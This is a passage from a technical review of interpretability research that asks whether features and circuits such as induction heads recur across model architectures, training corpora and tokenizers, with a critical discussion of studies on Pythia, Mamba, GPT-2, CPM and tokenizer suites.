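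The amount of variation depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. To keep most features at zero, older designs add a penalty on the total activation to the training loss (an L1 penalty), while TopK designs keep only the k strongest. The older designs gave more consistent results, and earlier researchers had reported more than 90% overlap with them on GPT-2.

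A raw comparison between two models is therefore hard to interpret. If two language models had exactly the same features, a researcher using SAEs like those for Llama 3 8B, with different SAE seeds, would find that the models share 30% of their features. The researcher might conclude that the models are mostly different, even though 30% is the highest score to expect in that setting. With the same SAE seed for both models, the score could instead be too high, because features that stayed near their starting points would match regardless of what the models had learned. The remedy is to vary the SAE seed and to report the score for two SAEs trained on one model alongside the score for two models.

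### Pythia and Mamba

As a control, Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture but was also trained on the Pile and uses the same tokenizer. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Mamba-130M has 24. Each Mamba layer applies a convolution that blends the last few tokens, then updates a state that it carries from one token to the next.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They then ran the models over a million tokens of text and recorded each feature's activation on each token. The score for feature i in Pythia is its maximum pairwise correlation,

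ρ<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j</sub> corr(v<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>j</sub>),

where v<sub>i</sub> lists the million activations of that feature, u<sub>j</sub> lists those of feature j in Mamba, and the maximum covers every feature in every Mamba layer. A score of 1 means that some Mamba feature rises and falls on exactly the same tokens. The measure compares when features fire and ignores the directions they point in, so differently rotated coordinates don't affect it.

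With nearly 600,000 candidates, some will correlate with any feature by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with random features, equal in number and sparsity to Mamba's, and the average stayed below 0.2. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with itself through a second set of SAEs. The averages were:

| Text used for the comparison | Pythia and Mamba | Two seeds of Pythia | One Pythia, two sets of SAEs |
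|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama (main result) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |

An earlier preprint by Wang and colleagues gave the OpenWebText row as its main result, so readers may meet either set of figures.

Each column adds a source of difference to the column on its right. New SAEs alone lower the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. A new model seed lowers it to 0.725, and a new architecture to 0.681. The total shortfall on SlimPajama is therefore

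1 − 0.681 = 0.194 (SAEs) + 0.081 (model seed) + 0.044 (architecture).

Retraining the measuring instrument reduces similarity more than four times as much as replacing a transformer with Mamba. On OpenWebText the three terms are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.02. The claim that most features are universal across these architectures rests on the last term being small.

No term in the sum measures the effect of the corpus. The three rows of the table differ only in the text Wang and colleagues used to compare finished models, and every language model in the table was trained on the Pile. To measure the effect of the corpus, they would have had to train one of the models on other text, which would add a fourth term to the sum. That term could be close to zero, or it could remove most of the remaining 0.681. The same is true of the tokenizer. Testing more architectures doesn't measure either effect. Wang and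 colleagues obtained similar, slightly lower scores with RWKV, a recurrent network, but they used a version that was also trained on the Pile.

The architecture term is also only a rough estimate, despite being given to three decimal places. Because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, a Pythia feature has twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the second Pythia, which probably makes the term too small. The term also depends on the direction of matching. When Wang and colleagues matched Mamba's features to their closest counterparts in Pythia, the average was 0.74, higher than the 0.725 for two seeds of Pythia, so the architecture term would be negative. They explain that more of Mamba's layers consist of simple features, which match easily. The average therefore depends partly on the model's mix of features.

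The main comparison also includes only one Mamba model and two Pythia models, so it can't measure how much two seeds of Mamba would differ. Michaelov and colleagues trained models from six seeds in each of three architectures, which would allow that comparison.

### Features that fire on single tokens

Some kinds of features matched much better than others, which the averages don't show. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected pairs with correlations close to 1 and found that they were typically very simple features that fire on a single token, such as a particular prefix, punctuation mark or digit. They also had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from 1 to 4, and simpler features generally had better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia.

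The tokenizer is a likely source of much of the agreement between Pythia and Mamba. Both models receive the same sequence of tokens, and each has a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. If an SAE on each model learns a feature for the token "urs", both features will fire on every "urs" token and nowhere else, so their correlation will be close to 1. This would be true even if the two networks had learned nothing similar about what "urs" means or what follows it. A model whose tokenizer never produced "urs" could not have this feature.

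The random baseline can't detect this, because it uses random SAE features and leaves the language models as they are. A network with random weights would be a better control, since it also has a different vector for every token. If SAEs trained on two such networks produced many single-token features with correlations near 1, that would show that such matches can arise without the language models learning anything.

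Some matches can't come from the vocabulary alone. Wang and colleagues show a feature in layer 6 of Pythia that fires on the phrase "more or less", with a counterpart in layer 12 of Mamba. To represent a phrase, a network has to combine several tokens, and both networks do so halfway through their layers. More generally, a feature in layer l of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 2l of Mamba, at the same relative depth. But a phrase feature may still depend on the corpus, because the phrase has to appear there often enough for a model to form a feature for it.

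Low correlations are also ambiguous. Two features with the same theme may respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation even though they are arguably the same feature. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not confidently identify any feature as belonging to only one architecture.

Wang and colleagues tried to cancel the effect of complexity by subtracting each Pythia feature's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and they conclude that these features are consistently present after the change of architecture. This conclusion is too strong. A single-token feature scores near 1 in both comparisons, so the difference is near zero whatever the architectures have learned. A feature that has no match in either model may score 0.15 in both comparisons, which also gives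 a difference of zero. It would be better to count only features that match well in the second Pythia and fire on more than one token.

The method also depends on a common tokenizer, because it correlates activations on the same tokens, and models with different tokenizers divide the text at different points. Researchers could extend the method by averaging each feature's activations over whole words, but they would then lose the single-token features that match best.

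### An induction circuit without attention heads

Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. Mamba lacks the two attention heads that make up a transformer's induction circuit, but it can still complete "A B … A" with B.

They used path patching, a method that replaces the activations on one route through a network with activations from a different prompt, and lets only chosen routes carry the effect forward. The altered prompts had another token in place of B or of the first A. If a route carries the information needed for the answer, patching it should lower the logit of B. They tested 128 random sequences in each condition, with the two occurrences of A between 8 and 128 tokens apart:

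1. Patch the running state just before the second A, one layer at a time. In layer 17 this lowered the logit by between 8 and 10. Layer 20 had a much weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.
2. Find the position at which the information enters the state of layer 17. Patching the input at B had no effect, while patching it one token later lowered the logit by between 9 and 17.
3. Find what that input contains. The convolution blends the current token with the three before it. Patching the contribution of either A or B lowered the logit by at least 8.

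Mamba joins A and B in the convolution and stores the pair in its state. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B. A transformer does much the same when a previous-token head copies the identity of A to the position of B, where the induction head later finds it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge that they have not quantified how similar the circuits are.

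The circuits differ in one detail. The transformer's induction head reads the information directly from the position of B, whereas Mamba writes it into the state one token after B, which Wang and colleagues call the off-by-one motif. The architecture doesn't require this delay, since the convolution already has access to A and B when the model reads B. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early test of indirect object identification, where information about each name entered the state at the following token. They don't know why it occurs.

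Mamba has the induction circuit if "the same circuit" means the same sequence of operations (join neighbouring tokens, store them, use one to retrieve the other), but not if the components and their positions must also correspond. The looser definition is reasonable for comparing architectures, because Mamba has no heads that could correspond.

### What would need another corpus

A single model that performs induction without attention proves that attention isn't necessary for induction, whatever text the model learned from. Wang and colleagues can also conclude that many features a transformer forms on the Pile, with this tokenizer, have close counterparts in Mamba. Because the two architectures process sequences so differently, this is evidence that the features don't depend on attention heads.

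Wang and colleagues study universality across architectures and list the effect of training as a separate question. But they also hope that such results will let researchers extend findings about transformers to language modelling in general, which requires more than one corpus. The comparison can't show whether Mamba and Pythia developed induction because all language modelling requires it or because it so often helps predict the repetitive code, legal opinions and web pages in the Pile. Wang and colleagues tested the finished models on random sequences, which rules out memorised phrases, but the circuit still formed during training on the Pile. Researchers could separate the two explanations by retraining both architectures on text with much less repetition and looking for the circuit there.

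## Experiments that change the training corpus

To find out whether a mechanism depends on the corpus, researchers have to train models on different text and keep everything else the same. Each new corpus requires another training run, so most of these experiments use small models or make small changes to the corpus. Deleting some samples from a short stretch of training, for example, leaves most of the corpus in place. Comparing an English model with a Chinese one removes nearly all the shared text, but the two models usually differ in other ways.

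### Deleting and adding training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that most help particular attention heads to form. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the induction head of the smallest model, they proceeded as follows:

1. They retrained the model, saving it often, and found the period in which its strongest induction head forms. They analysed steps 1,000 to 1,999, in which the model processes 1,024,000 samples from the Pile.
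2. They defined a function f that measures how well the head copies. It gives the model a repeated block of random tokens and adds up how far the head's output raises the logit of each correct next token.
3. For every sample z, they estimated how f would change if z had slightly more weight in training.
4. They took the 100,000 samples with the highest scores and retrained the model, once without learning from those samples and once with extra copies inserted at step 900.

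The estimate in step 3 uses an influence function:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's loss on the sample and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If training gives z a little extra weight ε, the model's weights move by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by ∇f turns this movement into a change in f. Chen, Luo and Pan include only the weights of the chosen head and approximate H, which would otherwise be too large to invert. The formula assumes that the weights already minimise the loss. That isn't true while a head is still forming, so the scores are only a rough guide, and the real evidence comes from retraining.

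In all four model sizes, removing the chosen samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. Chen, Luo and Pan present these results mostly as training curves, but they give some indication of the size of the changes. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the correct earlier token, and it reaches 0.4 to 0.5 once an induction head has formed. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1. In the largest, one head's score fell by 0.26 while the scores of other heads rose. Changing the data can evidently change which heads perform induction, so a researcher who followed only the first head would overestimate how much induction had weakened.

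Models trained with extra copies of the chosen samples eventually reached scores comparable to those of models trained without them. Chen, Luo and Pan infer that the heads result from the training distribution as a whole, and that influential samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. That seems right, although the deletions were fairly mild. In the smallest model, the top tenth of samples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so the rest of the corpus still contained many samples that helped the head to form.

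### What induction heads need from the text

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and a string that repeats "Aczg". Samples that helped one induction head usually helped the others too, but had much less influence on other kinds of heads.

Particular documents don't seem to matter much. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random ones. Even artificial text helped. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the most influential samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by the end of the period studied:

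| Pythia model | Score after ordinary training | Score with artificial samples added |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

All the patterns came from samples that influenced the 14-million-parameter model. Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own samples raised its score only to 0.521.

These results make it unlikely that Pythia models have induction heads because of a few unusual documents in the Pile. The heads may still result from the Pile's large amount of repetitive text, since none of these experiments removed all repetition. In one test, the induction score still rose when the model learned from only 5% of the samples in the period, but Chen, Luo and Pan chose the ignored samples at random, so the remaining text was about as repetitive as before. They also calculated influence scores for two OLMo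 2 models, which learned from a different corpus, but didn't retrain them because that would have been too expensive for models of that size.

A stronger test would compare corpora that differ widely in how much of their text is repeated. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two statistics that would help researchers choose them. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is the proportion of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the cat run", two of the six words are repeats, so the frequency is 1/3. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by a new word, so the reliability is 1/2. Researchers can calculate both statistics for any corpus before training a model on it.

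As a control, Chen, Luo and Pan added samples that matched the influential ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the text is). These samples helped less than the influential ones did, so two corpora with equal frequency and reliability could still differ in how strongly they encourage induction heads.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

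If a researcher trained a model on less repetitive text and found a different copying circuit, this wouldn't prove that the model copies by a different mechanism, because the method for finding circuits can produce different results even within one model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Without changing the corpus, they gave five existing Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, prompts made of tokens that are rarer or more common in the Pile.

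Bayat Makou and colleagues had models copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten distractors and then the first five tokens again, so the model should predict the target next. The researchers sorted tokens into four frequency bands matched for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between components and removes those that hardly affect the model's predictions. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

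They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either:

| Model | Same frequency band, new prompts | Different frequency bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap slightly but consistently, though tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues indicated that the models used the same computation for rare and common tokens. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with tokens from their own band, but the added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Swapping internal representations between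 bands also indicated a shared computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests separated the two rules.

The smallest model copied 30% of the rarest tokens correctly and 67% of the most common. The larger models copied at least 93% correctly in all four frequency bands, which together cover roughly a 150-fold range. Once a model is large enough, then, its copying mechanism doesn't seem to depend much on how often particular tokens occurred in training. These results don't show how the mechanism depends on the amount of repetition in the corpus, which was the same for every prompt.

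The overlap between repeated searches also provides a baseline. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits for the same task and frequency band shared only 38% of their connections. Researchers comparing models trained on different corpora would have to allow for this before attributing a difference to the corpus. They would also have to compare what the components do, because they can't test a list of connections from one model directly in another.

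### How often a fact must occur

For facts, the frequency of particular words matters much more. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They asked whether a single linear formula could approximate how a model gets from the subject to the answer:

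o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's representation of the subject (say, France) in a middle layer, o is its final representation just before it gives the answer (Paris), and W and b are the same for every country. They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject and counted how often the model then gave the answer belonging to another. They called the success rate causality and treated a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

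Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text. Average causality passed 0.9 at roughly the following numbers of co-occurrences per pair:

| Model | Corpus | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | the Pile | 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | 4,000 |

In OLMo, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear representations at that point, so they don't need a long training run. A correct answer doesn't require a linear representation either. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the linear formula worked poorly for them (44%), but OLMo 7B still named the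 right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the relationship between frequency and linearity carries over from one model to another. They trained a regression on OLMo to predict how often an answer occurs in the corpus from how well the linear formula works. They then applied it to GPT-J, adjusting for the different amounts of training text but using no counts from the Pile. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was much smaller from GPT-J to OLMo, where the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Predicting how often the subject and answer occurred together was harder, and the regression did little better than guessing the average when applied to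 OLMo.

A regression that works on both models is evidence that they follow a similar rule, in which facts that are frequent in the training data come to be represented linearly, but not that any particular representation would form regardless of the corpus. Under this rule, OLMo and GPT-J would both represent capitals linearly because Dolma and the Pile both mention capitals often. A model trained on text that seldom mentions them should lack the linear representation. Models may therefore converge on the rule even though the corpus determines which facts it applies to.

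Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models with different frequencies was too expensive. Frequently mentioned facts may also be easier to represent linearly for other reasons. For example, each country has one capital, and writers mention it in similar ways. To separate these explanations, researchers could take a rare relation, such as the one between stars and their constellations, add enough sentences about it to pass the frequency threshold, and see whether a linear representation forms. Fu and colleagues made a comparable change for numbers by disrupting the contexts in which they appear.

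### Subsets and variants of a corpus

Training models on different subsets of one collection removes the shared documents, but the subsets are still likely to contain similar amounts of code, repetition and so on. Agreement between such models would therefore mainly rule out individual shared documents as the cause. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters and variants that differ in seed, data order or the subset of data used. The variants produced different output distributions, which became more similar as training continued. The abstract gives no figures and, despite its title, compares only outputs, not mechanisms.

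Researchers who want to compare more varied corpora may not need to train their own models. *DataDecide* (2025) provides models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper is about predicting which corpora produce the best models, but researchers could also search the models for induction heads or linearly encoded facts. The 25 corpora are far from independent, since many are extracts from Common Crawl or filtered versions of one another. The Pile and OpenWebText, which Michaelov and colleagues compared, are not independent either.

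Another approach is to change one property throughout a corpus. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-2 models trained on English with altered verb endings. In one version, NoHop, a marker showing whether the verb is singular or plural comes directly after the verb. In the others, the marker comes a set number of words or tokens later, a counting rule unlike the rules of natural grammar.

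The study tested how the models make verbs agree with their subjects. It took two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied a representation from one into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other marker. All the models developed the same solution, which carries the subject's number through the representations at the relevant positions. The NoHop model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the rest. As with the induction heads, changing the text affected how quickly the mechanism formed but not whether it formed. This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on where the marker appears. But every version of the corpus still requires the model to carry information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and a corpus without agreement would be a more demanding test.

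### An English model and a Chinese model

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of CPM, trained on Chinese, that has the same architecture and number of parameters. The models' tokenizers must also differ, because the test used single-token names and GPT-2's English-based vocabulary has few if any tokens for whole Chinese names.

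The task was indirect object identification, which Xu also used. Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, had ChatGPT translate them into Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the translations. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.5% of cases, and CPM did so in 84.5%. The right name ranked first among all tokens in 97.5% of cases for GPT-2, but only 57.5% for CPM.

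Zhang and colleagues traced the circuits by path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues used on Mamba. GPT-2 and CPM both detected the repeated name, reduced attention to it and copied the other name, using similar kinds of heads at each step. The one clear difference was that GPT-2 has negative name-mover heads, which lower the probability of names, while CPM has a copy-suppression head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name using information from an earlier step. Both kinds of head work against copying a name, so this may be partly a difference in classification.

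Zhang and colleagues describe the circuits in GPT-2 and CPM as nearly the same, but they don't give a score for the match. They measured overlap only within BLOOM, a single model trained on many languages. The frequencies with which its heads were active on the English task had a correlation of 0.72 with those on the Chinese version and 0.48 with those on an unrelated English task. These figures show that one network reuses its heads across languages, but they don't measure agreement between GPT-2 and CPM, whose important heads were in quite different places.

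This result seems to conflict with Xu's finding that three English-trained models rely on different kinds of heads for the same task, but the difference in what the two studies measured may explain this. Zhang and colleagues looked for the kinds of heads already known from GPT-2 and found most of them in CPM, while Xu measured how much each kind contributed to accuracy. Xu's models might also look alike by Zhang and colleagues' standard, since Pythia and OLMo both depended heavily on S-inhibition heads. Zhang and colleagues could also have missed a different circuit in CPM, particularly because CPM often fails to rank the right name first.

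Testing a model trained on Chinese text provides information that testing another English model can't. English and Chinese corpora aren't fully independent, but for a mechanism that handles names and sentence structure, they are much closer to independent than two same-language extracts from Common Crawl.

Agreement is less likely where the languages differ. English changes the verb to mark the past tense ("walk", "walked"), while Chinese doesn't. Zhang and colleagues studied this in Qwen2-0.5B, which handles both languages. When they disabled the feed-forward networks in the last few layers, the model's top prediction was the correct past-tense verb on only 18% of English prompts, down from 58%. Accuracy on the Chinese prompts hardly changed (25% to 24%). This suggests that a model trained only on Chinese wouldn't need that part of the circuit, but confirming it would require testing such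 a model.

### What separate corpora still have in common

Using two languages removes shared sentences, but many other similarities remain. English and Chinese writers cover the same world events, companies, films and scientific results. Some of the text is translated, including news, software manuals and encyclopedia articles. Web pages in both languages also contain code, tables and markup, the repetitive material that helped induction heads form in Pythia. Chinese and English corpora may therefore be most alike in their repetition, which is the property that matters for copying.

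GPT-2 and CPM also have the same architecture, so comparing them can't show whether a model with a different architecture would learn the same circuit from Chinese text. Their corpora and tokenizers both differ, so either could explain a difference between their circuits. Similarities between the circuits are easier to interpret because they remain despite both changes.

Comparing models from different companies allows their designs to differ, but some of their training text is again shared. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examined how a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model process Python and Rust. Largely the same programming concepts had their own circuits in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But Qwen processed the concepts in about layers 17 to 19 and DeepSeek in layers 6 and 7, and this gap was the same for both languages.

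The study concludes that the task determines which concepts appear in a model and the model determines where they appear. The second conclusion fits the results for GPT-2 and CPM, and Trott's finding that the layer of previous-token heads varies even between seeds. The first is less certain because, although the developers trained the two models on different data, both datasets probably include public code. Some concepts may get their own circuits because they are common in that code. Researchers could check this by counting how often each concept occurs, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts, and testing whether the models still agree about equally common concepts.

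## Experiments that change the tokenizer

The comparison of GPT-2 with the Chinese model CPM could not separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the corpus. To separate them, researchers have to train models with the same architecture on the same corpus and change only the tokenizer. Several groups have done this, but they have mostly measured how well the models predict text rather than which circuits they use.

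### How a tokenizer can create a mechanism

A tokenizer determines which strings get a vector of their own. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it learned about "dog" but has to combine it with the plural ending, a step it doesn't need if "dogs" is one token. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a causal estimate by Lesci and colleagues that giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it into two, can make a model up to 17 times more likely to produce it.

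Indirect object identification is an example of how this affects a circuit. After "When Dursley and Davis went to the shop, Davis gave a book to", the next word should be "Dursley". If each name is a single token, the model suppresses the repeated "Davis" and copies the other name in one prediction.

Now suppose that another tokenizer splits the names into "D", "urs", "ley" and "D", "avis". The model needs three predictions, and each poses a different problem:

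1. It first has to predict "D". Both names begin with "D", so it can get this right without knowing who receives the book.
2. It then has to choose between "urs" and "avis". An induction head that looks for earlier occurrences of "D" finds one followed by "urs" and two followed by "avis", so simple copying favours the wrong name. The model has to suppress "Davis" here, one token later than with the first tokenizer.
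3. After "D" and "urs", an induction head can supply "ley" without help.

Detecting the duplicate is also harder. "D" occurs three times, so a head that detects only repeated tokens would flag both names. Comparing whole names requires earlier layers to combine the pieces of each name, probably at its last piece. But a head that copies from "ley" must then produce the first piece, "D", instead of the token it attends to.

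Even a single-token name may have a different token when it is repeated. Many tokenizers have one token for a word at the start of a text and another for the same word after a space, so a head that requires an exact match would miss the repetition. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models have induction heads that also match similar tokens, and these would catch it.

Most research on this circuit, including Xu's comparison of three models, avoids these complications by using single-token names. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), the researchers who found the circuit in GPT-2 replaced activations with their averages over prompts containing random names. Single-token names are practical for this method because names with different numbers of tokens would shift later words to different positions, and the averages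 would then mix activations from unrelated words.

### Suites of models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The models share an architecture, a training schedule and initial weights, and a token that occurs in several vocabularies starts with the same vector in each of those models. They differ only in their tokenizers, which come from existing models. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to about 256,000.

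Changing a tokenizer always changes something else about training. All 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 100 GB of text for the byte tokenizer and 471 GB for Gemma 2's. Training them all on the same text would have required far more steps for some models than for others. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in text by retraining four models on equal amounts. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain how robust the models were to perturbed ones.

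For their main test, Altıntaş and colleagues took simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, such as the capital of France, and introduced typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and similar changes. Accuracy fell by 24% on average, but by only 17% for the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, even though that tokenizer has a vocabulary of just 32,000 tokens and was fitted to English alone. They suspect that the model did well because its tokenizer represents a word in the same way in more contexts, such as with and without a preceding space. They can't confirm this, because existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once.

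Meister dealt with that problem by making 44 new tokenizers and comparing them with two existing ones, from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. The new tokenizers each have about 128,000 tokens. They differ in the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, the rules for dividing text before the algorithm runs, and the text used to fit them. Meister trained a model with 1.27 billion parameters for each of the 46 tokenizers on a mixture of mostly natural language. For about 20 of the new tokenizers and both existing ones, Meister also trained a model on equal parts of mathematics and code.

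The study compares measurements of the tokenizers with the models' performance, including how many bits the models need per byte of new text and how they score on tests of grammar and programming. One result shows how easily properties of tokenizers can be confounded. Models whose tokenizers divide long numbers at the thousands tended to score lower on BLiMP, an English grammar test (correlation −0.51), although the treatment of digits is unlikely to affect grammar. The five tokenizers built with the UnigramLM algorithm all had the same low score for dividing numbers, and their models had some of the highest grammar scores, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between these tokenizers and the rest.

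Meister also retrained five configurations three or four times with different seeds. When the models were ranked by bits per byte, most neighbours differed by less than the typical variation between seeds. A small difference between two models with different tokenizers therefore can't be attributed to the tokenizers without more seeds, and the same is probably true of differences between their circuits. Neither suite's main results concern internal mechanisms, but both groups have released their models, so other researchers could study those mechanisms.

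### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes provides a more extreme test because it has to assemble every word itself. Altıntaş and colleagues describe the multilingual models mT5 and ByT5 as sharing an architecture and training data. They cite work by Dang and colleagues that compared the two models' internal representations and found that ByT5, which reads bytes, needed more layers to encode information about word forms. A mechanism that uses this information would presumably have to sit later in ByT5 than in mT5, even if it worked the same way in both.

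Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, had a byte model with a billion parameters repeat strings of several English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model kept attending to the same position while it produced several bytes in a row. They conclude that the network collects information about each chunk of text in one place, in effect building its own tokens.

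They tested this by dividing the text into chunks of about four bytes and replacing the representations within each chunk with their average. Doing this in seven late layers of the 28-layer model, without retraining it, hardly changed its performance on other tasks. The same intervention damaged a model with an ordinary tokenizer in almost every range of layers. This contrast is hard to interpret because, if each average also covered about four tokens in the second model, it would have merged several words rather than several letters.

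If the conclusion is right, changing the tokenizer may change where in a network words are assembled more than it changes what happens to them afterwards. From the middle layers onwards, a byte model's copying mechanism could then resemble that of a model with word-sized tokens. But Wang, Luo and colleagues studied copying only through attention patterns. They did not disable the heads involved or test whether those heads form an induction circuit. Their byte model also received extra vectors for short sequences of bytes, so it did not have to learn all its chunks from single bytes. The ordinary model lacked these vectors and was trained with a different recipe, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

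Researchers can also convert an existing model into a byte model, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) does this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and describes an earlier conversion of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Converted models keep most of their parent's weights, so finding an induction circuit in one would show only that the circuit can survive a change of tokenizer, not that it would form under the new one.

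### Two copies of English in one model

Two studies from 2026 isolated a different property of the vocabulary, namely whether two pieces of text share any tokens. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) studied why models often fail to use in one language what they learned in another. To exclude the differences in grammar, script and subject matter between real languages, they trained models on two copies of English. A token numbered t in the first copy is numbered t + V in the second, where V is the vocabulary size. The tokenizer cuts both copies at the same places, and only the identity of the tokens differs.

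To measure transfer, Gaber and colleagues added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictitious company sells. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each copy. They then tested the model on the facts in one copy and fitted the equation

accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂,

where N₁ is the number of times a fact appeared in the copy used for the test and N₂ is the number of times it appeared in the other. The transfer score is 100 × β₂/β₁, averaged over both directions. It is 100% if reading a fact in the other copy helps as much as reading it in the same one, and 0% if it doesn't help at all. The results were:

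| How the two copies were related | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens, 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| Same token numbers, but with different meanings in each copy | −2.6% |
| 20% of each token's vector shared with its counterpart | 8.6% |
| 50% of each token's vector shared | 82.7% |
| Separate vectors that start out identical | 78.6% |

The small negative scores are noise around zero. A model that had learned a fact in one copy of English could not use it in the other. When Gaber and colleagues made matching tokens share half of their vectors, most of the transfer returned, and it approached 100% as the tokens shared more. Giving matching tokens identical vectors only at the start of training worked less well, because the vectors then diverged.

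This is strong evidence that vocabulary affects transfer by itself. The copies had the same grammar and were split into tokens at the same places, and transfer was still absent when Gaber and colleagues used the same documents for both, apart from the invented facts. A simple shortage of shared tokens can't explain this either, because in the third row of the table the copies shared every token number but not what the numbers meant. Vocabulary also affects transfer between real languages, though it is not the only cause. Replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of an English translation, in the original word order, raised transfer between Arabic and English from 0.9% to 12.6%, compared with only 3.0% when the dictionary was shuffled.

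*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) used the same construction with up to eight copies and models of 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. When random tokens replaced the second of two copies, the model learned English as efficiently as with one copy. The extra training therefore seems to come from learning the same structure more than once.

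The network has enough capacity for a shared solution, since the model learned as fast as with a single copy when Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical initial vectors. Gaber and colleagues found that the same change did not produce full transfer, but they measured facts rather than loss, and a model may share grammar between copies more readily than facts. Models trained on examples of translation between the copies quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies this did not reduce the duplication. With eight copies and a billion parameters, it helped only when translations made up at least about half of the training data.

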